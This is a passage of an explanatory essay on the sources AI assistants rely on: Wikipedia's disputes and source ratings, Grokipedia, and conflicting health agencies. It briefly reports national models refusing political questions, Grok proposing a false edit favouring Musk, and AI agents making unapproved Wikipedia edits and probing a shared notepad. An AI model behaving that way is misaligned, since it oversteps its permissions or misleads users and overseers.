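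AI models from different countries already answer differently. Asmolov cites journalists' tests in which the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused many questions about the war, and others in which China's DeepSeek declined to discuss sensitive Chinese politics. Russian models also avoided Chinese politics, and Chinese models restricted discussion of Russian politics. If each country's assistant learns from fact-checkers approved by that country, each could score well when tested against their verdicts while contradicting the others. An assistant that counts how many fact-checkers agree, or trusts any organisation that calls itself a fact-checker, could also mistake a state's network for independent confirmation.

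Asmolov proposes that AI respond to contested political claims by separating verifiable facts from disputed interpretations and from the assumptions behind them, and by showing how different sides see the same event. It would stop ruling such claims simply true or false. This would answer part of the complaint about opinions rated as facts, and it would suit a claim like Obama's promise. Asmolov insists that some claims remain better supported than others, and acknowledges that the approach is largely untested. But somebody must still decide which statements count as verifiable. A government that calls a massacre a matter of interpretation would benefit if an assistant accepted that description. To reject it, the assistant needs a source it has reason to trust.

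## Wikipedia and the dispute over its neutrality

Wikipedia's editors argue in public about how to describe disputed events, and AI assistants draw on the resulting articles. American conservatives accuse the editors of a liberal slant, and several pro-Israel organisations accuse them of hostility to Israel.

### How a contested sentence survives

On most pages, anyone can add a sentence with a source. An editor who objects can remove it, and the two should then discuss it on the article's talk page. An editor who undoes others' work on a page more than three times in a day risks a block. If the discussion stalls, either side can open a request for comment, which invites other editors into the discussion and usually runs for about a month before an uninvolved editor closes it. After that, anyone who wants to change the sentence has to win a new discussion, so a sentence can stay for years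 partly because its opponents are tired of arguing. Only editors with at least 500 edits and an account at least 30 days old may edit articles on the Arab–Israeli conflict.

In July 2024, after one such discussion, editors renamed an article about allegations of genocide in Gaza "Gaza genocide", and its opening later described the genocide as a fact. Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, objected on the talk page in November 2025. He wrote that the article stated a highly contested claim in Wikipedia's own voice, and proposed an opening that would report who used the word and who rejected it. Many editors, whom Wales had no power to overrule, replied that the neutrality policy gave more weight to specialists on genocide, most of whom accepted the term, than to the governments that rejected it.

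Both sides appealed to the same policy but disagreed about which sources to count. The policy can't settle that until somebody has decided which sources are reliable.

### The list of rated sources

In 2017, editors of the English Wikipedia banned most uses of the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, citing poor fact-checking and fabricated stories. The next year they began a list of sources whose reliability had come up repeatedly, and they set each rating by public discussion. These are some of the ratings:

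| Rating | Outlets usually placed on the left | Outlets usually placed on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | *The Guardian*, *The Nation*, MS NOW | *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Daily Telegraph* |
| No consensus | Salon, Jezebel | *National Review* |
| Generally unreliable | Daily Kos | The Federalist, The Daily Wire, Fox News on politics and science |
| Deprecated | Occupy Democrats, The Grayzone, MintPress News | *Daily Mail*, Newsmax, The Epoch Times |

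Editors should normally avoid a "generally unreliable" source, and they may cite a deprecated one for little more than uncontroversial facts about itself. Breitbart News, Infowars and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, are also on a spam blacklist, which stops editors from saving links to them.

Some ratings cover only certain subjects. Editors judged Fox News biased but generally reliable in 2010, advised caution with its political and scientific coverage in 2020, and now rate that coverage generally unreliable. That rating doesn't cover its other reporting or its local stations. In June 2024 editors also rated the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish civil rights group, generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but they still accept it as a source on most other extremism in the US.

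Conservatives point out that far more well-known outlets on their side have low ratings. Like a count of PolitiFact's False ratings, this count can't show whether the raters or the outlets are responsible for the gap. In *Polarization and Reliability of News Sources in Wikipedia*, Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza matched the news outlets cited in English Wikipedia articles with scores for political leaning and separate ratings for factual reliability. They found a moderate but systematic liberal lean in these citations, which remained after they controlled for reliability. A preference for accurate outlets therefore probably doesn't explain the whole lean, although the result depends on reliability ratings that conservatives also dispute.

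The list has a large effect on articles. Aitolkyn Baigutanova and colleagues found in 2023 that once editors had deprecated or blacklisted a source, the median lifespan of a citation to it fell by more than two-thirds. If editors find no replacement, they may also remove the sentence the citation supported. The list also affects due weight, the prominence an article should give each view, because a view that appears mainly on Newsmax and in The Epoch Times counts as marginal.

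Suppose there are 20 true stories about a governor. Ten are favourable and have been reported only by outlets that Wikipedia's editors have deprecated. The other ten are unfavourable and have appeared in newspapers with good ratings. A Wikipedia article that follows every rule will contain only the unfavourable ten, and a model trained on it will learn those ten from it. Nothing in the article will show that the others are missing. An audit of the assistant's citations won't reveal the omission either, because it will count a link to Wikipedia and none to the deprecated outlets.

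Editors can fairly answer that they have no reporters to check a story, and that a story no careful outlet has confirmed is more likely to be false. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson argued in 2023 that Wikipedia became firmly opposed to pseudoscience and conspiracy theories as editors reinterpreted its vague rules, and that editors more sympathetic to fringe views lost the disputes over those rules and left. By this account, the same process made articles on vaccines more accurate, gave Wikipedia a reputation for leaning liberal, and reduced the number of conservative editors available to debate other subjects.

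### Measuring slant

In a 2018 paper, Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared Wikipedia with the expert-written *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They searched 3,918 pairs of articles on US politics for phrases that one party in Congress used much more than the other. Republicans favoured "death tax", for example, where Democrats said "estate tax". About 73% of the Wikipedia articles contained at least one such phrase, compared with 34% of *Britannica*'s, and Wikipedia leaned more towards the Democrats. But Wikipedia's articles were longer, and the two encyclopedias showed almost the same amount of bias per word.

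Pairing the articles was a good idea because both encyclopedias covered the same people and events, so a difference between them can't come from Republicans having behaved worse than Democrats. It could still come from the level of detail, since a longer article on a tax dispute has more room to repeat the politicians' own words. Britannica, the basis for comparison, may also be biased, and the articles date from about 2012.

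The gap between paired articles was smaller when Wikipedia's version had more revisions. Defenders of Wikipedia often cite this as evidence that a crowd corrects itself, but popular articles attract more revisions and may also have better sources, which could explain the smaller gap. In an earlier study of about 28,000 political articles, Greenstein and Zhu found that Wikipedia's initial Democratic lean had faded over its first decade, mostly because people added new articles with the opposite slant, while individual articles changed only slightly. Balance across articles helps a reader who browses widely more than it helps an assistant, which usually retrieves one article at a time.

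David Rozado's *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, which the conservative Manhattan Institute published in 2024, is the study that critics now cite most. Rozado collected Wikipedia passages that mentioned any of 1,628 politically charged terms, mainly the names of politicians, judges, journalists and institutions. He used a language model to label each mention as positive, neutral or negative. Right-of-centre figures tended to be mentioned more negatively than left-of-centre ones. Rozado called this tendency mild to moderate, and it varied between groups of people.

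This method can't distinguish biased writing from an accurate account of a politician's record. An accurate article about a senator who goes to prison will be negative, and the averages were not adjusted for convictions, scandals or failed policies. If one party had more of these in the period covered, its average would be lower even if the articles were unbiased. The model that did the labelling may also have had a political lean. A stronger test would compare how articles describe the same kind of event, such as an indictment, for politicians of each party.

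Rozado also tested whether OpenAI's models contain similar associations. These models represent each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar ways get similar lists. Rozado measured how close each name's list was to those of positive and negative words, and found some of the same associations as in Wikipedia. This fits the theory that models pick up Wikipedia's slant from training on it, but they also trained on newspapers and much of the rest of the web, which could have produced the same associations. Researchers could help settle the question by training two models that are identical except that one is trained without Wikipedia.

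### Sanger's proposals and the congressional inquiry

Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, helped write its early rules and left in 2002. In September 2025 he published Nine Theses for reforming it. He wants Wikipedia to allow competing articles on the same subject, abolish its blacklist of sources, return to its original neutrality policy and let the public rate articles. He would also replace decisions by consensus with an elected legislature, identify the most powerful editors by name and end indefinite blocks.

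Editors blocked Sanger indefinitely in June 2026, after he started a project to recruit groups he considers underrepresented, such as American conservatives and Hindus. They accused him of canvassing, or alerting sympathetic people to a discussion in order to sway it. According to Twin Cities News Talk's *Wikipedia Blocks Co-Founder Larry Sanger After Bias Reform Campaign* (2026), he denied this, said he had only wanted to broaden participation, and compared the process to judgement by a "faceless mob". The rule against canvassing is meant to keep one side from winning a discussion by bringing in its friends. But it also makes an imbalance among editors hard to correct, because recruiting people from an underrepresented group looks the same as canvassing.

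Sanger makes a more specific complaint about sources, arguing that some outlets with good ratings are as partisan as Fox News and that some facts appear only in sources that editors may not use. The hypothetical governor's article shows how a fact could appear only in such sources. Allowing competing articles would stop the fight over a single text, but it would leave the choice between them to whoever relied on Wikipedia. An assistant that retrieved a liberal and a conservative article on the same event would have to choose one or report both, and reporting both might create false balance.

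Complaints about coverage of Israel focus more on editors' conduct. In March 2025 the ADL reported that at least 30 editors had worked together to slant articles against Israel, citing how often they communicated and edited the same pages. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, replied that the ADL's data did not support its conclusions. The ADL had reason to be hostile, because Wikipedia had downgraded it as a source on this subject nine months earlier. Still, in January 2025 Wikipedia's own arbitration committee had found serious misconduct and banned eight editors, from both sides of the dispute, from the topic. The committee rules on behaviour, not content, so its decision doesn't show which way the articles lean.

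The House Oversight Committee opened its inquiry in August 2025. James Comer, its chair, and Nancy Mace, who chaired a subcommittee, wrote to the Foundation about organised attempts to manipulate articles, citing the ADL's report and research on pro-Russian propaganda. They asked how the Foundation detects coordination and requested records that included identifying details of editors whom the arbitration committee had disciplined. The Foundation said it welcomed the chance to respond. Twin Cities News Talk still listed the inquiry among lawmakers' investigations in June 2026. The letter doesn't measure slant, so it adds little to the academic evidence.

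The Foundation usually replies to charges of bias that volunteers decide what articles say and how to rate sources, and that it does not intervene. This protects articles from pressure on the Foundation, but it also means that a newspaper with a bad rating can appeal only to the editors who gave it. Granting the request for real names would make powerful editors more accountable, but it would also put some of them in danger. *The Forward*, a Jewish newspaper, reported in January 2025 that the Heritage Foundation planned to identify and target editors it accused of antisemitism. Repressive governments have sent editors to penal colonies, according to The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026).

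### Grokipedia

Elon Musk, who calls Wikipedia "Wokepedia", launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, on 27 October 2025. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, reports that Musk's programmers told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and add, modify and delete. The site began with about 885,000 articles and now has more than six million. Readers can only suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects.

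Much of Grokipedia's text comes from Wikipedia, the encyclopedia it was meant to replace. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared the two when Grokipedia launched and found many close matches, including some identical passages. Indicator, the publication that Mantzarlis co-founded, found that more than half of Grokipedia's entries largely followed Wikipedia, while a smaller group, often on sensitive topics, was heavily rewritten. An assistant that finds the same statement in both encyclopedias may therefore have only one source for it. On the rewritten topics, the two can contradict each other.

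Grokipedia doesn't use Wikipedia's source list, so it gives some idea of what happens without those restrictions. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that its articles were longer than Wikipedia's and had many more citations, but that a higher share of the sources were questionable. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront dozens of times and in some cases cited conversations with Grok. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta quotes an analysis by Mantzarlis in which nearly 22% of the Grokipedia articles examined relied on sources that Wikipedia blacklists, compared with 2.0% on Wikipedia. That comparison depends on the list being right, and Wikipedia naturally does well when judged by its own editors' ratings. But Triedman and Mantzarlis found a similar pattern using a broader measure of quality, and Stormfront is clearly a bad source whether or not the list is right.

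Sanger's own review supports this criticism. He traced several inaccuracies in *Grokipedia* to bad sources and wrote that the site lacked the human judgement needed to second-guess them. His objection to Wikipedia's blacklist can still hold, since editors could judge each source case by case, but they started keeping a list because that would take a great deal of work.

Recent studies of political slant mostly compare Wikipedia with Grokipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) summarises earlier work that found Wikipedia broadly neutral overall but less so in political articles. One study it cites found that both sites mostly used left-leaning framings, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia.

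Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, looked at biographies of American politicians. For each sentence, a classifier (a model that labels text) estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. The researchers then calculated

lean = mean P(supports conservatives) − mean P(supports liberals)

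and subtracted Wikipedia's lean from Grokipedia's. In February 2026, Grokipedia's version was further to the right for 89% of 572 Republicans, by an average of 0.126. For 590 Democrats the share was 53% and the average shift only 0.001. The results for the same people were almost identical in November, after Grok had apparently rewritten much of the site.

For 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, Koch and Posztos related the shift to a score based on their votes, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative:

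shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × score

The study concludes that Grokipedia moves politicians further towards both ends of the political spectrum instead of favouring a party. But by its formula, a politician at −0.5 moves 0.05 to the left and one at 0.5 moves 0.18 to the right. The conservative's shift is nearly four times as large, so politicians also move to the right overall. Because the study only compares the two sites with each other, it can't show whether this is a conservative slant, as Grokipedia's critics will say, or a correction, as Wikipedia's critics will say.

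A politician's record is the same whichever site describes it, so the shifts must come from what each author included and how they worded it. The classifier can't distinguish between the two. Where Wikipedia reports that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed an abortion law, Grokipedia adds "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the classifier's estimate of the probability that the author supports conservatives rises from almost 0 to almost 1. The description is accurate, though "pro-life" is the movement's own name for itself. Wikipedia's lean also rises with a politician's conservatism, at about half Grokipedia's rate, which suggests that the classifier partly responds to the positions an article describes.

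Koch and Posztos also checked whether Grokipedia favoured Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent at least $100,000. The 27 Republicans in those races shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar races without that spending. The difference could easily be chance, so it isn't evidence of special treatment, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect.

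Grokipedia's factual errors are easier to demonstrate. Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, found that one article had merged his life with that of a baseball coach of the same name. His own article had 32 errors in 5,600 words, while Wikipedia's 700-word version had none. Seven of the errors seemed to be invented. Yet he thought Grokipedia included useful context that Wikipedia often lacks, and noted that his Wikipedia article contained no criticism of his work. One person's biography is a tiny sample, but Adair could check it from his own knowledge.

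Grok also proposes its own edits. On 31 January 2026, a day after the US government released more files about Jeffrey Epstein, it suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him. The Columbia Journalism Review points out that they had mentioned him several times.

DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, report that the editing then stopped without an announcement from xAI. They first noticed suggestions that had waited more than six weeks for a decision, when the usual wait had once been about three minutes. They submitted an undisputed fact, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June, and it stayed in the queue. In a sample of 34,519 pages, they found no decisions dated after late April and 13,002 suggestions still waiting. Among about 480 pages with archived copies from before and after 24 April,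 none had changed. The log of past decisions was also unreliable, because a mass rewrite in March had relabelled many accepted edits as rejected.

Editing resumed in late September, and ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026) describes a new version with a page of live edits. The five-month halt still shows a risk for assistants that rely on such a site. A Wikipedia article can also go out of date, but its history shows when someone last edited it and what they changed.

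Assistants cited Grokipedia before and during the halt. Ahrefs told *The Verge* in January 2026 that the site had appeared in about 263,000 of 13.6 million ChatGPT answers, or 1.9%, while English Wikipedia appeared in 2.9 million, or 21%. An Ahrefs count from March found roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across several AI systems and 25 million of Wikipedia, according to DiResta and Robertson. Wikipedia's lead was 11 to 1 in the first count and about 70 to 1 in the second, but the difference doesn't show that Grokipedia lost ground, because the first count covers answers from ChatGPT, which cites Grokipedia more than most assistants do, and the second covers citations from many products.

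### Wikipedia's dependence on AI companies

AI companies need Wikipedia's text, and Wikipedia needs readers, some of whom become editors or donors. Axios' *Wikipedia weathers AI, political storms* (2025) reported that Maryana Iskander, then the Foundation's chief executive, said in May 2025 that AI had so far only strengthened Wikipedia. Five months later the Foundation announced that human page views from March to August 2025 were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. Diff's *Wikipédia à l'heure des innovations numériques* (2026), on the Wikimedia movement's news site, adds that articles answering a single factual question have lost much more traffic than average. Those are the questions an assistant can most easily answer without sending anyone to the page.

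The Wikimedia Foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (November 2026) confirms that human readership is still declining but gives no new yearly figure. Automated programs increasingly imitate people. The Foundation improved its detection of them in March 2025 and June 2026, which lowered the reported human count each time. It can't apply the newest method to data more than 90 days old because it deletes detailed logs to protect readers' privacy. A comparison between years would therefore mix real losses with drops caused by better detection.

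AI's role is also uncertain. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports a University of Washington estimate that Google's AI-written summaries cut visits to Wikipedia from search by about 5%. Google disputes the measure. Short videos and social media have drawn readers away too, but in the Foundation's research, users named search summaries and chatbots as the main reasons they visit less.

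Marshall Miller, a senior director at the Foundation, told Observer (*At 25, Wikipedia Navigates a Quarter-Life Crisis in the Age of A.I*, 2026) that although visits have fallen, more people than ever may be getting Wikipedia's knowledge through other platforms. But those people don't see the talk page or an edit button. Miller said that measures of volunteer activity had begun to slip and that the Foundation expected lower page views to reduce that activity further. If Greenstein and Zhu are right that heavily revised articles are less biased, losing editors could make articles more slanted as well as more out of date, and assistants would repeat these flaws to users who can't correct them.

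The Foundation has responded by charging for heavy use. Its paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, gives companies fast access to large amounts of text that remains free for everyone to read. Google and Amazon were early customers, and *AI Giants Share Wikipedia's Costs* describes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity announced for Wikipedia's 25th anniversary in January 2026. OpenAI is not on that list. Wales had complained the month before that donors were not giving money "to subsidize OpenAI costing us a ton of money", as quoted in The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors.

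The costs come from bots that copy pages in bulk. Clubic's *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* reports that bots accounted for 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic last year. The article covers a July 2026 press conference with Wales and Bernadette Meehan, Iskander's successor. The Foundation wants companies to pay for this use, name Wikipedia in their answers and link to the articles. It also plans tighter limits on bots, and The New York Times reports that it already slows down some of them.

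Some automated activity now goes beyond copying. Diff's *AI and the Future of Wikimedia* (2026) recounts the Foundation's statement that AI agents, which it believes OpenAI operated, made unapproved test edits, changed a citation tool's settings and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a shared notepad. The agents also sent millions of requests that may have contributed to a partial outage of one of the Foundation's services in May. The Foundation found no evidence that they had compromised its systems.

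English Wikipedia's editors have banned the use of AI to create or rewrite articles, except for basic copyediting of one's own text and translations that a person then checks. The ban also matters to AI developers, because a model trained on AI-written articles would learn partly from other models' mistakes. Editors have to enforce the ban largely by reading, which will be harder if there are fewer of them.

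## When scientific and government bodies disagree

Fact-checkers and Wikipedia editors defer to official bodies on hard scientific questions, and assistants often do the same. This stops working when two bodies give different answers, or when one body changes its answer. Such conflicts have several causes, and an assistant that misidentifies the cause will probably give a bad answer.

### Different questions: aspartame

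In July 2023 the World Health Organization (WHO) seemed to contradict itself about aspartame because its cancer agency, IARC, and the committee on food additives were answering different questions. IARC assessed whether the sweetener can cause cancer at some dose and called it "possibly carcinogenic". The committee assessed how much people can safely consume and left the daily limit unchanged.

The committee first set its daily limit of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in 1981. It took the highest daily dose that had not harmed rats, 4,000 milligrams per kilogram, and divided it by 100 as a safety margin. One can of diet soda a day gives a 70-kilogram adult about 3 to 4 milligrams per kilogram, or 7% to 11% of the limit.

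The official bodies did disagree about some of the evidence. IARC relied mainly on three studies that linked artificially sweetened drinks to liver cancer in people. The committee found the evidence unconvincing, partly because the gut breaks aspartame down completely into substances that people also absorb from ordinary food. The FDA said the studies had significant shortcomings and didn't justify IARC's classification. It also sets a higher limit of 50 milligrams per kilogram, or about 12 to 17 cans a day, compared with the committee's 9 to 14.

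This dispute matters to toxicologists but hardly affects someone who drinks a can a day. A good answer to that person gives the dose first, then explains what IARC's label means. An assistant that wrote "WHO agencies are divided on whether diet soda is safe" would be inventing a disagreement, because IARC never assessed how much is safe.

### The same weak evidence: youth gender medicine

Some adolescents with gender dysphoria (distress at a mismatch between their sex and gender identity) take drugs that delay puberty, and later sex hormones. Hilary Cass, a British paediatrician, reviewed this care for the National Health Service in England and published her final report, the Cass Review, in April 2024. She relied on systematic reviews by the University of York for the evidence.

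The York team found 50 studies of puberty blockers and 53 of hormones, and rated one in each group as high quality. It excluded the 43 low-quality studies from its synthesis and used the other 60, 58 of which were of moderate quality. Critics who said, as many did, that Cass had thrown out 98% of the research were wrongly counting those 58 as discarded. The team could draw no conclusion about whether blockers relieve dysphoria or improve mental health, but it found suggestive evidence that hormones improve mental health in the short term.

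Cass recommended that doctors prescribe blockers for this purpose only in research, and that they use "extreme caution" with hormones before the age of 18. In December 2024 the British government indefinitely extended its ban on new prescriptions of blockers outside research. In February 2026 it paused a planned trial after the medicines regulator raised concerns.

The Endocrine Society, a US-based society of hormone specialists, made a very different recommendation without claiming much better evidence. Its 2017 guideline rated the certainty of the evidence low or very low, yet suggested puberty blockers and recommended hormones for adolescents who meet its criteria. In 2023, the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) reaffirmed its support for access to both treatments and at the same time commissioned its own systematic review.

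Two panels can agree on the evidence and still recommend opposite things if they weigh harms differently. Suppose a treatment helps with probability p, bringing a benefit b, and otherwise does harm h. It is worthwhile on average when

p > h / (b + h)

Let p be the probability that the treatment helps rather than harms. A panel that counts the harm as half as large as the benefit will recommend the treatment when p is above 1/3, while a panel that counts the harm as twice as large will require p above 2/3. If weak studies show only that p is between 0.35 and 0.65, the first panel will recommend the treatment and the second won't. In this dispute, the possible harms of treating include lower bone density and infertility, while the possible harms of waiting include distress and permanent bodily changes from puberty. Better studies would narrow the range for p, but panels would still have to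 decide how to weigh fertility against distress.

The US Department of Health and Human Services published its own review of treatment for gender dysphoria in minors in May 2025 and a final version that November. The review found the evidence of benefit very uncertain, emphasised the risks, and was favourable to psychotherapy. President Trump had ordered it in January 2025, in an executive order that already condemned the treatments as mutilation, so the department had a conclusion to defend before the review began. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) said the review misrepresented medical consensus. The AAP and the Endocrine Society later declined invitations to peer-review it, while the American Psychiatric Association accepted.

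The HHS review's political origin is a good reason to distrust its emphasis and choice of experts, but a weaker reason to reject its rating of the evidence, which is close to what other reviewers had found. But the review mostly summarised existing systematic reviews, including York's, so an assistant shouldn't count HHS and Cass as two independent assessments.

In February 2026 the American Society of Plastic Surgeons advised its members to delay gender-related surgery until patients are at least 19, and the American Medical Association (AMA) agreed that surgeons should generally wait until adulthood. Neither statement withdrew support for puberty blockers or hormones, which the AAP and the Endocrine Society still endorsed then. A 2025 guideline from medical societies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland allows both treatments after careful individual assessment, while Sweden and Finland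 restrict them more tightly.

An assistant can therefore say with some confidence that the evidence is weak. It can't honestly conclude from this that "doctors agree that this care is necessary" or that "science has shown that this care is harmful", though it could cite an official body for something close to either claim.

### A verdict that changed: airborne COVID-19

On 28 March 2020 the WHO posted on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". At the time it held that the virus spread mainly through droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two, and through contaminated surfaces. It considered smaller floating particles a risk mostly during certain hospital procedures.

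Contrary evidence was accumulating. At a choir practice in Washington State on 10 March, 61 people sang together for two and a half hours, and 53 of them became ill. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published an investigation of the outbreak in May. In July, 239 scientists signed an open letter urging health authorities to recognise airborne spread. The WHO responded within days that it could not rule this out in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. It described spread through inhaled particles more plainly in April 2021, and used the word "airborne" on its main page about transmission that December.

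The CDC changed its position more abruptly. On 18 September 2020 it posted guidance that the virus commonly spreads through particles in the air, then withdrew the text three days later, explaining that it had posted a draft by mistake. On 5 October it acknowledged that airborne spread sometimes happens. An assistant that always followed the CDC's latest page would have changed its answer three times in under three weeks.

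New evidence was only part of the reason for the change, because some of the relevant physics was old. Health agencies had long treated particles above 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) as droplets that fall quickly. The time a small particle takes to fall through still air is approximately

t = 18ηH / (ρgd²)

where H is the height, η the viscosity of air, ρ the particle's density, g the acceleration due to gravity and d the particle's diameter. From 1.5 metres, a particle of 100 micrometres reaches the floor in about 5 seconds, one of 20 micrometres in about 2 minutes and one of 5 micrometres in about 33 minutes. Air currents keep them up for longer. Particles well above the agencies' cut-off can thus cross a room, as aerosol scientists had been saying for years.

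Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's chief scientist during the pandemic, said in 2022 that she regretted not calling the virus airborne much earlier. The agency had demanded strong proof of airborne spread but not of droplet spread. An assistant in April 2020 could have noticed this difference only by reading the specialists' arguments, because nothing on the official pages indicated that the denial of airborne spread was less certain than it sounded.

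### A change of leadership: the CDC on autism

Until 19 November 2025, the CDC told readers that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. It then replaced that text with *Autism and Vaccines*, which called the earlier assurance "not an evidence-based claim" on the grounds that research had not ruled out infant vaccines as a cause. No major study had appeared that week to explain the change. The CDC is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, whose secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had linked vaccines to autism for years.

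On the page, HHS cites the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure that the information they publish is objective and sound, and argues that a statement about all vaccines went beyond the research. Its best example is the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link between that vaccine and autism. Federal reviews in 2014 and 2021 also found insufficient evidence. Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) quotes a department spokesman as saying that the new text reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science".

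HHS is right that researchers have studied some vaccines more thoroughly than others. For the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, however, the same reviews found strong evidence of no association with autism. The CDC reports this finding on the page, then discounts it because the studies were observational and might have missed vulnerable children. It is far less strict with evidence for a link. It treats the rise in both autism diagnoses and vaccine doses since the 1980s as a reason for further study, although many other things rose in those decades. It also cites a higher rate of Asperger's syndrome in one part of a Danish study of 50 conditions that found no increased risk overall. Even if vaccines had no effect on any of the conditions, 50 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce two or three "significant" results by chance, on average.

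The page is also inconsistent. HHS claims that health authorities ignored studies supporting a link, but then describes how reviewers examined two such studies and why they found them insufficient. More fundamentally, no number of studies can rule out every possible effect in every child. If the CDC had to rule all of them out before denying a link, it could never say that vaccines don't cause a particular condition.

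After the CDC changed its position on vaccines and autism, the AAP's president, Susan Kressly, replied that since 1998 researchers in seven countries had conducted 40 high-quality studies of more than 5 million people and found no link, according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. Debra Houry, who had resigned as the CDC's chief medical officer in August 2025, said the agency's scientists had no part in the change. Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy founded, called the change "the biggest health reversal of our lifetime". The Hill's *CDC reverses its stance on vaccine autism link* (2025) reports that the AMA and the association of state health officials both restated that the evidence shows no link.

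The CDC kept the statement that vaccines do not cause autism as a heading on its website because Kennedy had promised Senator Bill Cassidy, whose vote he needed, to leave it there. An asterisk on the heading leads to a note about the agreement, and the text below disputes the statement. Software that copies only part of the page into a model's input could therefore present either the statement or the text disputing it as the CDC's position.

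The CDC revised the page again in July 2026, while Cassidy was withholding support for Erica Schwartz, the nominee for CDC director. The agency added that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism, and Cassidy then backed Schwartz, who has since become director. Funk (2026) reports in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* that the revised page still said the claim of no link between vaccines and autism was not evidence-based. The page also still cited a 2010 study of hepatitis B vaccination and autism in boys that the publisher had retracted in May for "fundamental methodological flaws", according to NOTUS's *The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*.

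### Hepatitis B and the court order

The CDC had recommended a hepatitis B shot for every newborn since 1991. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), and began appointing replacements. On 5 December the new panel voted 8 to 3 that if a mother tests negative for the virus, the parents should decide individually whether to vaccinate their baby (CDC, *ACIP Recommends Individual-Based Decision-Making for Hepatitis B Vaccine for Infants*, 2025). The CDC adopted the change on 16 December.

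HHS's *Fact Sheet* justifies dropping the guidance for universal hepatitis B shots at birth by saying that prenatal screening is reliable, that mothers in the US very rarely infect their babies, and that families at low risk should have a choice. HHS did not dispute that the vaccine is safe and effective, and it still advised a shot within 12 hours of birth for babies whose mothers test positive or have an unknown status. Scientific American's *CDC Formally Drops Guidance for Universal Hepatitis B Shots at Birth* reports that some panel members also raised concerns about safety data, despite dozens of reassuring studies.

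Supporters of the universal dose say it protects babies when tests miss an infection, hospitals lose results, or someone else at home has the virus. About nine in ten infants infected at birth develop a chronic infection, which can lead to liver cancer decades later. How much choice parents should have is partly a question of values, so this dispute resembles the one over gender medicine more than the autism page does, although the evidence for the vaccine is far stronger.

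The AAP and other groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy of the federal court in Massachusetts suspended the appointments of 13 panel members, all votes the new panel had taken, and a January memo that had cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11. Murphy wrote in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the government had probably broken the law by bypassing the panel in January and by appointing an unbalanced one. He stressed that he was regulating the government's procedure, not what it may say about vaccines. The plaintiffs had not challenged the autism page, so the order did not affect it.

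The CDC then restored its schedules to the versions of 2 July 2025, including the routine hepatitis B birth dose, according to MHA's *CDC Restores Immunization Schedules After Federal Court Order*. The government has appealed only the suspension of the 13 appointees, so a victory would not revive the December vote or the January schedule. The chief appeals judge criticised Murphy at a hearing on 6 October for not explaining why blocking the appointees was justified, Raymond reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The appeals court has not yet ruled.

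The restored recommendation is still not permanent, so any correct answer about the birth dose needs to say what date it applies to. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* explains that Murphy's order lasts only until the court decides the whole case, and that HHS can issue new vaccine recommendations without violating it. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* reports that Kennedy has not seated replacements, but that the CDC has asked for nominations.

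### The government's own chatbot

The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single entry point to federal services, with a chatbot advertised as answering "only from official government sources". The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok and draws on about 29,000 government websites. Céline Gounder, a physician and journalist, sent it 37 questions and described the results in CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*.

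Many of the answers were good. The chatbot told a user with chest pain and a numb left arm to call 911 at once, and it began its answer about a toddler who had swallowed blood pressure pills with Poison Control's number. It correctly explained when people can enrol in Medicare drug plans and how to appeal a Medicaid decision. It said that smoking causes lung cancer and that raw milk is no healthier than pasteurised milk. Its Spanish answers matched its English ones.

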